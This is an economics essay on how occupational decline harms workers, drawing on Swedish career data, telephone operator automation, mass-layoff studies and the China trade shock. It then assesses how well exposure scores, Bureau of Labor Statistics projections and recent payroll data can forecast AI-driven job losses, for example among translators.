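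The growth of their sector is also unproven. The campaigners' report values Britain's creative industries at £124.6 billion, but this figure measures the sector's size, not its growth. The official definition includes software companies, which could expand for years while magazines and advertisers buy fewer drawings.

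## What workers lose when their occupation declines

The number of US interpreters and translators fell by 5.6% between 2023 and 2025, almost entirely among the self-employed. Several thousand people may have lost their livelihood, or people may have retired while fewer newcomers took their place. Translators who kept working may have earned as much as before or far less. Some people who wanted to become translators may have been unable to enter the occupation.

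When an occupation declines, the number of jobs can fall, workers can be dismissed, their lifetime earnings can drop, and newcomers can be shut out. These losses often happen together, but each can happen without the others. The New York printers with lifetime job guarantees kept their wages while their occupation disappeared. Many translators who moved to post-editing machine translations kept their work but earned less for it.

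### Shrinking without dismissals

People leave every occupation each year to retire, raise children or do something else. If a share $a$ of the workers leaves each year and employers hire nobody, a fraction $(1-a)^T$ remains after $T$ years. If the number of jobs falls by a share $D$ over the same period, employers have to dismiss at least

$$\max\{0,\ (1-a)^T - (1-D)\}$$

of the original workforce. With 5% leaving each year, an occupation that loses half its jobs gives these results.

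| Time taken to lose half the jobs | Original workers still there if nobody is hired or dismissed | Minimum share dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 40% |
| 5 years | 77% | 27% |
| 10 years | 60% | 10% |
| 14 years | 49% | 0% |

A rate of 5% is plausible. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, found that only 29% of Swedish workers who were aged 25–36 in 1985 still had the same occupation in 2013. That is equivalent to about 4.3% leaving each year, in a group too young for many to have retired. (Some had stopped working, and a change in Sweden's occupational codes probably created a few false moves.)

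Employment in US prepress trade shops fell by 64% in about twenty years. Annual attrition of 5% with no hiring would produce the same fall over that period, so the headcount alone is not evidence of dismissals. Some workers may still have lost their jobs, since one shop may close while people are retiring from another. The number of jobs for theatre musicians fell by half in two years, which is far too fast for attrition to explain.

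### Swedish careers from 1986 to 2013

Edin and colleagues used records covering the whole Swedish population to study what people already in an occupation lose when it declines. Their main sample has about 877,000 workers aged 25–36 in 1985, who were old enough to have settled into an occupation and would still be under 65 in 2013. They added up each person's employment and earnings from 1986 to 2013.

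The researchers identified declining occupations by comparing the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the US government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which describes about 400 occupations. They counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than 25%. The handbook is detailed enough to separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Sweden's later statistics use broader categories, which tend to merge shrinking occupations with ones that fared better. The occupations that declined in the US generally shrank in Sweden too. They included typists, office telephone operators, seamstresses and machine fitters, and together employed 13% of Swedish workers in 1985.

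Before the decline began, men in these occupations had scored 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower than other men on the cognitive and psychological tests that Sweden gave to military conscripts, so they might have earned less even without the decline. Edin and colleagues therefore compared workers of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings, which removed almost all of the difference in test scores. A stricter comparison also accounted for each worker's industry and broad type of work, and for the growth that the 1986 handbook had forecast for the occupation.

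| Workers in declining occupations, relative to | Similar workers | Similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation by 2013 | about 33% lower | about 18–26% lower |
| Time in employment over 28 years | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Total earnings over 28 years | 5% less | 2% less |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

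The stricter comparison is less likely to mix the effect of decline with other differences between occupations, but it also compares workers whose occupations fared more similarly. The true average loss is probably 2–5%. Put another way, a 10% relative fall in an occupation's employment went with a fall of about 1% in its workers' career earnings.

These losses are relative to other workers. The median Swedish wage grew by about 1.8% a year after inflation, or roughly 65% over 28 years, so a worker who fell 5% behind could still end up much better off than in 1985. Edin and colleagues argue that their figures are an upper limit on the losses caused by occupational decline, because some of the gap comes from technology raising pay in other occupations. That holds only if workers in other occupations did not lose on average. People leaving a declining occupation might move into similar ones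 and push down pay there, which would make the measured gap too small. When the researchers excluded the most similar occupations from the comparison, the estimated loss rose only slightly, to 3–6%.

In the stricter comparison, no earnings losses appeared for the first five to ten years. The annual losses were largest during the deep recession of the early 1990s and the milder one after 2008. Workers spent about a third of the lost working time in registered unemployment and a little under a tenth in government retraining. People aged 37–48 in 1985 lost slightly more working time than the younger group, about half of it because they retired earlier. Declines that the researchers could link to a particular technology, such as the personal computer, caused about the same losses as other declines.

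### Typists and cashiers

Losses differed greatly within occupations. Workers who were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8–11% of their career earnings and 1.2–1.4 years of employment. The average loss of earnings was only 2–5%, so the better-paid two-thirds must have lost about 3% at most.

If people could change jobs instantly and at no cost, the best-paid workers in a declining occupation would lose most. Edin and colleagues explain why with a model in which typists can become cashiers. Typists chose typing because it paid them more than working a till would have. The worst typists would also be poor cashiers, but the two jobs pay them similar amounts, so they would lose little by switching. The best typists earn much more from typing, and few of them would be equally outstanding cashiers, so they would lose more.

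Suppose a weak typist earns 100 and could earn 90 as a cashier, while a strong typist earns 200 and could earn 150 as a cashier. If typing pay falls by 40%, to 60 and 120, both become cashiers. The weak typist loses 10% of their earnings and the strong typist loses 25%.

The result changes if finding a new job takes time, and takes longer for workers who would be worse at that job. Suppose the search costs the weak typist 40 and the strong typist 5. The weak typist would have only 50 left after switching, so they stay and earn 60, a loss of 40%. The strong typist still switches and keeps 145, a loss of 27.5%. Low-paid workers now lose a larger share of their earnings because the search cost keeps them in the declining occupation, which fits the Swedish data. The lowest-paid third also spent an extra 63 days unemployed over 22 years, about 20% more than the average.

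A further version of the model adds dismissals. Weak typists who lose their jobs have to search for work whether or not they stay in typing, so some become cashiers against their wishes, while strong typists leave by choice. In the data, the lowest- and highest-paid workers were both more likely than those in the middle to leave a declining occupation, though this pattern was weaker after adjusting for sex, age and region. The researchers added switching costs because the simpler model did not fit their results, so these costs are a possible explanation, but the researchers did not test it against others.

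Swedish institutions may have limited the losses. Unions generally accepted new machines because they expected the government to help displaced workers find other jobs, and there is some evidence that Swedish retraining raises earnings. The estimates also measure pay before tax, so taxes and benefits would have made the fall in income smaller still. But Edin and colleagues had earlier found similarly modest losses in the United States, using noisier data, so generous institutions can't be the whole explanation. Occupations also declined gradually in both countries, which gave workers time to move.

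### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

American telephone operators had much less time. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. From the late 1910s, AT&T began installing equipment that let customers dial local numbers themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the cutover to the new equipment took a few minutes. It usually covered a whole city at once, except in the largest cities.

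*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared 261 smaller cities that switched to mechanical telephone exchanges by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After the switch, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 was 50–80% lower. Operators had been about 2% of the female workforce, and nearly 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 had done the job at some point.

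Turnover among operators reached 40% a year, so a company could in theory have lost almost two-thirds of them in two years by not replacing those who left. But the average combines many young women who stayed briefly before marrying or taking another job with others who made a career of it. A cutover did the most harm to the women who had not been planning to leave.

Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace women who changed their names when they married. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had no cutover to dial service.

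Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city with a cutover were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to be operators than comparable women elsewhere. Among those aged 26 or over at the start, the chance of having any job was about 7 points lower, compared with a typical rate of 57%. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Women who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so this figure compares the typical pay of occupations and misses any woman who kept the same kind of job for less money.

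A government survey from the time, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that 51 of 78 displaced telephone operators were working a year later. Eighteen were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and had taken lower pay.

The next generation did better. In cities with a cutover, the share of young women with a job hardly changed, even though one of the most common first jobs had almost vanished. The share rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, compared with a loss of 0.66 points in operator jobs. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so this estimate alone can't quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs.

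Evidence on what young women did instead makes a recovery more credible. Among those in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in secretarial and typing jobs rose by 0.52 points and the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81. Together, these increases offset almost nine-tenths of the fall. But women aged 16 to 20 more often ended up in restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

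Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone calls did not create these jobs, since AT&T usually raised its charges after a cutover and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers might already have wanted a stenographer but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. The new secretarial work is an example of the new-task effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, but most of the women who benefited were not the ones who had lost their jobs.

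Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. Manufacturing cities also adjusted less well, perhaps because factories mostly hired men.

### Mass layoffs

Studies of people who lost their jobs when an employer cut staff heavily find much larger losses. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to study workers who had been with one employer for at least six years. They classed a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. To estimate what each person would have earned without losing the job, they used the person's earlier earnings and those of workers who had stayed with their employers.

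In the long term, workers who left these firms earned 25% a year less than they otherwise would have. Their pay began to fall about three years before they left, as the firm got into trouble, so a study starting on the day of dismissal would miss part of the loss. Even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot. In the version published in 1993, Jacobson and colleagues report that losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the former industry and the local labour market. But everyone in their sample had long service. Age may have mattered more among telephone operators because the older ones had also spent longest in the job.

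Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how lost earnings vary with the unemployment rate when workers lose their jobs. They followed men aged 50 or under who had worked for a larger employer for at least three years and lost their jobs when it permanently cut its workforce by 30% or more. They totalled each man's losses over 20 years, discounted by 5% a year so that later losses counted for less. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8%. The average loss was $77,557 in 2000 dollars, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*.

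| Workers | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Swedes in declining occupations | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years |
| The lowest-paid third of them | 8–11% of earnings over 28 years |
| US men in mass layoffs, average year | 12% of discounted earnings over 20 years |
| Pennsylvania workers who left distressed firms | 25% a year in the long term |

In percentage terms, which give the fairer comparison, the average Swedish loss was less than half the loss from an American mass layoff. Edin and colleagues also express the Swedish losses as between one and 2.2 times a worker's initial annual earnings. This makes them seem as large as the American losses, but the Swedish total covers more years, includes decades of wage growth and is not discounted.

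The Swedish and American results can both be right because they average over different people. Everyone in a mass-layoff study has lost a job, while most people in a declining occupation have not. If one worker in five lost a job and 12% of future earnings because of the decline, and the other four lost nothing, the average loss across the occupation would be 2.4%, which is within the Swedish range.

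Mass-layoff studies also focus on the most damaging kind of job loss. The United States had about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter note that many, perhaps most, did the worker little harm. A worker laid off after six months has few skills tied to that employer, while a long-serving one may have risen to a wage that no other firm would pay.

What such workers lose is less clear. One explanation is that they used to work for unusually generous employers. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, tested this in Washington State after the 2008 financial crisis and found that it explained only 17% of the earnings loss. Most of the loss came from lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly, rather than from shorter hours. Unemployment benefits do little for these workers because they are already back at work, but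 wage insurance would help.

### Factory towns

A plant closure can harm the town as well as the plant's workers. The clearest evidence comes from the rapid growth of US imports from China after 2000. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) combined tax and census records to follow individual workers and commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, until 2019.

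Areas whose factories competed with Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs and did not get them back. After 2010, however, employment measured by place fully recovered as these areas more than replaced the lost jobs with jobs in other industries, many of them in restaurants, shops, health care and schools.

The former factory workers did not share in the local recovery in employment. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to have moved to another area. People without a college degree and those who were already badly paid did worst. Almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, while the incumbents, as Autor and colleagues put it, "age in place". An accurate forecast of total local employment in 2019 could therefore have badly misled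 a factory worker about their own prospects.

The telephone study found a similar contrast between incumbents and entrants, although displaced operators were somewhat more likely than others to move away. Chinese competition also differed from an ordinary occupational decline because it could close whole factories. A firm that buys word processors needs fewer typists but keeps its accountants and drivers, who still spend money in town. When a factory closes, workers in all these jobs may be looking for work at once, and local shops lose customers. Autor and colleagues cite research linking the imports to lower local tax revenue, cuts in public services and more children in poverty. Cheaper goods were some compensation, but shoppers everywhere benefited from them, not just those in the affected areas.

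Workers recover by moving into other jobs, so their losses are larger when the decline is fast, demand is weak or the job cuts are concentrated in one area. Each of these conditions leaves more people competing for fewer vacancies. A sudden decline also leaves no time for retirements to absorb some of the cuts. These conditions often occur together, as they did in western Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, where unemployment was above 10%. It is therefore hard to tell how much each contributes to a 25% loss.

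### How severe, and for whom

Strong evidence shows that new technologies severely harm long-serving employees who lose their jobs in a mass layoff, especially during a recession. Evidence also shows severe harm to older workers whose occupation disappears almost overnight. Many of the telephone operators over 25, for example, stopped working altogether. Low-paid workers in a gradually declining occupation lose around a tenth of their career earnings, which is serious but far from ruinous. The evidence does not show severe harm to the average worker in such an occupation, or to young people who start their careers after the decline while other employers are hiring.

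A small average loss can include a few very large ones. If one worker in twenty lost 60% of career earnings and everyone else lost nothing, the average would be 3%. Edin and colleagues report losses by thirds of an occupation, which shows who is most at risk but not how much the worst-off workers lost. Their results rule out large losses for most workers in a typical declining occupation, but not for a small group like the ten people in the hypothetical economy of a thousand whose incomes fall by 60%.

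Freelancers are largely missing from the American layoff studies, which define displacement as losing a job because an employer cut staff. They may adjust more easily because they already have several clients, or less easily because they have no redundancy pay and often no unemployment insurance. Translators describe pay cuts larger than most of the average losses in these studies, but these are individual accounts, and nobody has followed a representative group of translators for ten or twenty years.

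### Past declines as a guide to AI

The operators' jobs disappeared suddenly, but Feigenbaum and Gross expect most present-day automation to take longer, which would give people more time to choose other careers. Edin and colleagues, however, warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster than in their Swedish data and might also make other jobs harder to find at the same time.

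Both descriptions already fit parts of the translation market. The number of US translators fell by 5.6% between 2023 and 2025, almost entirely among the self-employed, while the number on employers' payrolls held steady. If payroll jobs start to decline gradually, retirement could absorb much of the loss. Retirement could not absorb the loss on the main freelance marketplaces, where new translation projects fell by almost half in two years. The Swedish estimates are a reasonable starting point for employees, but would probably be far too optimistic for people who depended on those marketplaces.

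The number of occupations that decline matters as much as how fast they decline. A typist could become a cashier because shops still needed cashiers. When the Swedish study began, 87% of workers were in occupations that did not later decline sharply, and telephone operators lost their jobs while demand for secretaries was growing. If AI reduces demand for translators, illustrators, copywriters and secretaries at the same time, workers in each group lose some of the jobs they might have moved into. An estimate of workers' losses based on one occupation that declined while most others did not would then be too low, even if each occupation shrank no faster than typing did. New workers would also have fewer alternatives, which is one reason the early signs of weaker hiring among young workers exposed to AI matter.

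AI may also change which workers within an occupation lose most. Few highly skilled occupations declined in the Swedish study. Professionals who have spent years acquiring a skill often earn much more from it than they could from anything else, so they can lose more when their occupation declines, as the best typists do in the model without switching costs. Finding another job quickly protects them less if the new job pays half as much.

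## Forecasting which occupations will shrink

Translators today want to know whether there will be fewer of them in ten years, as typists did in 1981. Some forecasters try to answer this question by scoring what a machine could do. Government statisticians project how many people each industry will employ in each job. Economists also look for early declines in recent employment data.

### How to build an exposure score

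In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they judged 37 of 70 occupations to be fully automatable. They then trained an algorithm to predict those judgements from nine government ratings of each job, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity it requires, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an occupation with a probability above 0.7 as being at high risk.

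Three years later the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated the share at about 9%. They used the same 0.7 threshold and expert judgements, but scored individual workers, using a survey in which people described their own tasks. Suppose 40 of 100 bookkeepers do mostly routine entries and score 0.9, while the other 60 spend much of their time with clients and score 0.6. Their average is 0.72, so scoring the occupation puts all 100 at high risk, while scoring each worker puts only 40 at high risk. The gap between 47% and 9% comes largely from the choice to score occupations or workers, and hardly at all from disagreement about what computers can do.

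Researchers score an occupation's exposure to language models task by task. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 sort tasks into three classes. A language model alone could halve the time needed for tasks in the first class, without loss of quality. Tasks in the second class would also need software built around the model, and the rest were unexposed. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, three in the first class and four in the second, its score is 0.3 when only the first class counts, 0.5 when the second class gets half weight, and 0.7 when both count in full.

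*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) cites this research for the estimate that up to 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks automated. "Automated" is too strong, because the estimate includes tasks that workers would still do themselves, but in half the time.

Newer scores also use records of what people do with AI. The economists Massenkoff and McCrory give a task full weight if people hand it over to Claude and half weight if they use Claude as a helper, as Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* If people hand over two of the ten tasks in the example and get help with two more, the occupation scores 0.3. This measure is closer to how people use AI now, but its data come from the customers of one company.

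### Exposure without a direction

*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reports that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten US employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980, although many people had expected the computers of the 1960s to reduce their numbers. According to Deming and colleagues, secretarial jobs and back-office jobs such as billing have fallen by more than half as a share of US employment since 1990. Any sensible exposure score would have put office clerks near the top in both periods, but it could not have shown whether the occupation would grow or shrink. That also depends on demand for the sector's product, the occupation's share of costs, how the exposure is spread across tasks, and whether the machine helps workers or competes with them.

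Patents offer one way to tell whether a technology shrinks or expands an occupation. Research by David Autor and others, which Deming and colleagues summarise, separated inventions that automate a job's work from inventions that make its workers more productive. Between 1940 and 1980, factory jobs were highly exposed to the first kind and shrank as a share of employment, while office jobs were highly exposed to the second and grew. But the researchers classified those inventions with decades of hindsight about how people had used them. Forecasters don't have that hindsight for AI, and one translation agency can use a model to assist its translators while another uses the same model to replace them.

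### How official projections work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected employment in detailed occupations since the 1960s, mainly to help people choose careers and to help colleges plan courses. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, describes how it starts. The bureau projects what households, firms and governments will buy, traces those purchases back through each industry's suppliers, and divides each industry's output by expected output per hour to get its employment. It then multiplies by the industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation, and adds up the results:

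$$E_o = \sum_i N_i \, r_{i,o}$$

where $N_i$ is projected employment in industry $i$ and $r_{i,o}$ is the share of it in occupation $o$.

Suppose the printing industry employs 500,000 people, a tenth of them typesetters. If output grows by 32% and output per worker by 10%, the industry will need 600,000 people. If typesetters remain a tenth of the workforce, their number will rise from 50,000 to 60,000. If an analyst expects new technology to halve their share, the forecast is 30,000 instead, so it depends almost entirely on the analyst's judgement about that share.

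*The National Industry-Occupation Employment Matrix, 1970, 1978, and Projected 1990* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1981) describes how analysts projected employment by occupation around 1980. The table covered 425 occupations in 260 industries, or more than 110,000 combinations. Analysts first extended past trends in each occupation's share of an industry's employment, then changed them where they saw a reason to, such as a new production method. They often adjusted the large shares but let the old trend continue for many of the small ones, so the occupations whose collapse would be least visible in the totals also got the least attention. The bureau also assumed that current technological trends would continue.

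For its projections to 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave analysts guidelines for how much to change an occupation's share of employment: 10% for a small change, 20% for a moderate one, 35% for a large one and 50% for a very large one. For comparison, the number of theatre musicians in the US fell by 81% between 1926 and 1934.

### The forecast for 1990

Carey (1981), in *Occupational employment growth through 1990*, published the bureau's projections in three versions, with different assumptions about the labour force, output and productivity. The next table compares them with later official counts.

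| Occupation | 1978 | Projected for 1990 | Counted in 1984 | Counted in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenographers | 262,000 | 322,000–341,000 | 172,000 | 105,000 |
| Typists | 993,000 | 1,255,000–1,330,000 | 922,000 | 662,000 |
| Compositors and typesetters | 123,000 | 121,000–130,000 | – | – |

(The later counts of typists include word-processor operators. The bureau revised its occupational categories in 1983, so comparisons with 1978 are approximate.)

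If the actual 1990 figures lay between those for 1984 and 1995, even the lowest projection was at least 36% too high for typists and 87% too high for stenographers, who took dictation in shorthand. The bureau expected almost no change in the number of typesetters. A comparable count for 1990 is harder to find, but employment in prepress trade shops fell by nearly two-thirds in the two decades after 1987. Desktop publishing arrived in 1985, so a forecaster in 1981 could hardly have allowed for it.

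The error for stenographers is harder to excuse because their numbers were already falling. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) lists stenographers and telephone operators among the ten occupations that lost the most workers between 1972 and 1980. Yet all three of Carey's versions showed the number of stenographers growing, by 23%, 30% and 24%. They showed total employment growing by 23%, 31% and 24%, so the bureau in effect expected stenographers to keep the same share of all jobs. It also expected the number of telephone operators to increase by at least a fifth, although its previous projections had overestimated their number in 1980 by 181,000.

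Past experience supported the forecasts, however. The clerical share of employment had been rising for forty years, and earlier warnings about computers had proved wrong. Hunt and Hunt found that clerical employment did not clearly fall in any year between 1958 and 1981. It clearly fell in 1982, but a deep recession made the cause hard to identify.

By November 1983 the bureau had reversed its earlier view of typists. In *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) expected word processors to reduce the number of typists. But the bureau's next projections, for 1984 to 1995, had typist employment growing by 3.5%, and it fell by 28%. The same projections were almost exactly right about stenographers, whose employment was projected to fall by 41% and fell by 39%. The bureau could project a decline well once it was far advanced, but a projection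 that late is of little help to someone who has just trained in shorthand.

### The wider record

The bureau's forecast of total US employment in 1990 was 0.9% too low, but its average error for the detailed occupations it could check was 21%. The number of clerical workers grew by 27% over the decade, more than the 20% the bureau had projected, while typists and stenographers were losing work.

In *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, Rosenthal (1992) could check only 132 of the 687 occupations in the 1980–90 projections because definitions had changed. Of those, 24 shrank although the bureau had projected growth. Nearly half of the 24 grew between 1983 and 1990 in another official series, so some of the apparent failures may be measurement errors. Carey published an earlier set of projections, but Rosenthal notes that its figures for 1990 were nearly identical. The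 article's abstract describes the projections as conservative, with too many occupations expected to grow at an average rate.

More occupations could be compared in the 1984–95 set. Employment fell in 117 of them, and the bureau had foreseen a decline in only 37. The average error was 29% for occupations with fewer than 100,000 workers and 12% for those with more than 500,000. To find the source of the errors, the bureau reran the forecasts with the actual industry totals, then again with the actual staffing patterns. Wrong staffing patterns caused more of the error than wrong industry totals did. Most of a technology's effect on a particular occupation enters the calculation through staffing patterns.

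Rosenthal thought the bureau had been reluctant to project declines. It has since changed its practice, and it projected that 125 occupations would shrink between 1996 and 2006. But better data and models had not made the projections more accurate between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. The current projection that the number of US interpreters and translators will grow by 2% in ten years deserves some weight, since most occupations move in the projected direction, but it is weak evidence against a collapse.

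### Employment data since ChatGPT

Researchers can also look for losses as they happen. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They reported in 2025 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% in relative terms since generative AI became widespread, with little effect on older workers. To separate the effects of AI from a firm's general troubles, they controlled for shocks that affected everyone at the same employer.

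Employment in an exposed group can fall by 13% relative to a less exposed group even if the exposed group lost far fewer than 13% of its jobs. For example, if employment rises by 10% in the less exposed group and falls by 4.3% in the exposed one, the ratio of exposed to less exposed employment falls by 13%. According to Meng and Chen, an August 2026 revision puts the gap at 19% for the two most exposed fifths of occupations. They also report that the estimate shrinks after adjusting for education, and that part of the decline began before generative AI.

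The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 is another possible cause. A study by Tucker, also described by Meng and Chen, found a 12.4% decline among exposed workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to interest rates than others on the measure they used, and that the decline within firms became statistically clear only in 2024. But Meng and Chen found similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, which generative AI could not have caused.

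Denmark allows a closer test, because its official records link workers to employers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and compared the later pay and hours of those who used chatbots with those who did not. They found no significant effect on either. They also found a decline among young workers similar to the American one, but Karger and colleagues report that it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI. In the 2026 version, the decline was still not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. This is the best evidence that something other than AI is involved, but it is not conclusive, because a firm might stop hiring juniors because of what it expects AI to do, or lose business to a competitor that uses AI.

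The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has tracked whether the mix of US occupations is changing unusually fast. Its 2025 report found the mix broadly stable, and its 2026 report found no clear decline in employment in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because a large drop in employment among young workers can have little effect on an occupation's total. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% cut in their employment reduces the total by about 1%.

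Pay is no clearer as a signal of which occupations will shrink. Davis, cited by Karger and colleagues, found that wages in highly exposed sectors had not fallen, although employment there had lagged since late 2022. But hiring fewer junior workers is enough to raise a firm's average wage.

### How much job loss the null results allow

A null result (no statistically clear effect) could mean that AI has eliminated few jobs, or that the data are too noisy to show the losses. Meng and Chen tried to estimate how large the losses could be.

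US workers aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour with AI therefore saved roughly 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen's model is

$$\Delta \ln L_o = -\,q\,h_o,$$

where $L_o$ is employment in an occupation, $h_o$ is the share of its working hours spent with AI, and $q$ measures how strongly that time reduces employment. If employers turned every hour saved into fewer jobs, $q$ would be about 0.36. An occupation that used AI for a fifth of its hours would then lose about 7% of its jobs.

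Using a national household survey, Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison and found that $q$ could be as high as 0.39. In a second comparison, based on work by Chandar, $q$ could be as high as 0.45, while full conversion of saved time into lost jobs would put it at 0.35. Neither comparison rules out full conversion or zero job loss. If the model is right, though, they make it unlikely that job loss far exceeds the time workers say they save.

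The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and Meng and Chen chose some of their methods after seeing the results. They also assume that the hours spent with AI are proportional to an occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad groups, hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as this assumption implies. If single occupations follow the same pattern, the null results rule out even less. The measured loss could also be too large because it counts some job changes twice. A displaced translator who becomes a waiter lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group.

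A larger survey of employers gives more precise estimates but is no more conclusive. Across 686 occupations, a one-standard-deviation increase in observed exposure was associated with 0.7% slower employment growth from 2022 to 2025, with a standard error of 0.8%. Without controlling for broad occupational group, the figure is 2.7%. But exposed occupations had also lagged by about 1.6% between 2016 and 2019, before they had generative AI to use.

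### Twenty-three translators

These studies pool hundreds of occupations, and a loss in a single small occupation is much harder to detect. A monthly survey of 50,000 workers in a country with 160 million, roughly the scale of the US household survey, would have one respondent for every 3,200 workers. It would therefore include about 23 of the 73,900 US interpreters and translators in 2025. By chance alone, that count would typically vary by about its square root, or nearly five people, from one sample to another.

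Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the expected fall has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the survey would normally find $n$ members of an occupation and a share $f$ of the jobs disappears, the smallest fall it can reliably detect satisfies

$$n f = 2.8\sqrt{n + n(1-f)}.$$

With $n = 23$, a comparison of two separate monthly samples could reliably show a decline only after 67% of all translators had left the occupation.

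| Workers in the occupation | Respondents in a month | Smallest reliable fall, two months compared | Smallest reliable fall, two years compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6 | none, even if all jobs go | 65% |
| 73,900 | 23 | 67% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 156 | 29% | 15% |
| 3,000,000 | 938 | 13% | 6% |

(The last column treats a year of interviews as worth four independent months, because the survey returns to the same households.)

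Real surveys do somewhat worse, since they sample people in clusters and some respondents describe their jobs differently between interviews. A steady decline over several years is easier to detect than a single drop, but by the time it shows in the data, many of the occupation's workers will already have lost work.

This casts doubt on part of the evidence about translators. Rosenthal describes how the bureau has traditionally counted the self-employed from its household survey. If these figures were counted that way, the fall in self-employed US translators from about 25,100 to 20,700 would correspond to a drop from about eight respondents a month to between six and seven. Even with a full year of interviews, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. The decline on freelance marketplaces is better evidence.

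For employees, payroll records avoid the small samples of household surveys because they cover millions of people. Official surveys of employers are also much larger than household surveys, but the US survey combines answers gathered over three years, so a sudden fall in an occupation's employment takes time to appear in full.

### An index of occupational change

Deming and colleagues use an index they call churn to measure how fast the mix of occupations changes. They add up the changes in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade, counting increases and decreases alike as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of US employment and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the index.

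By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period since 1880, as farm work disappeared and office work expanded. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest, although Frey and Osborne's forecast that computers threatened nearly half of US jobs dates from that time. They had estimated what computers might become able to do, so a calm decade does not refute them, but it shows that a high score is a poor guide to when an occupation will shrink. The pace of change picked up after the pandemic. Retail sales jobs were already declining before then. They fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues think AI used by online shops may have contributed to that decline.

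The index is useful for testing claims that the whole labour market is changing faster than ever, but it is poor at detecting concentrated losses. Suppose ten occupations with 2% of jobs each shrink by a twentieth. Together they lose one percentage point of employment, and the index changes by the same amount as it would if a single occupation with 1% of jobs disappeared.

Small occupations barely affect the churn index. Translators and interpreters hold about 0.05% of US jobs. If all of those jobs were replaced by jobs in another occupational group, churn would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, a small fraction of what sales contributed. Churn would not rise if the new jobs were in the same group, and the groups are broad because Deming and colleagues use only about 20 to compare data back to 1880. The index also does not distinguish occupations that shrink through retirement from those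 that shrink through dismissals.

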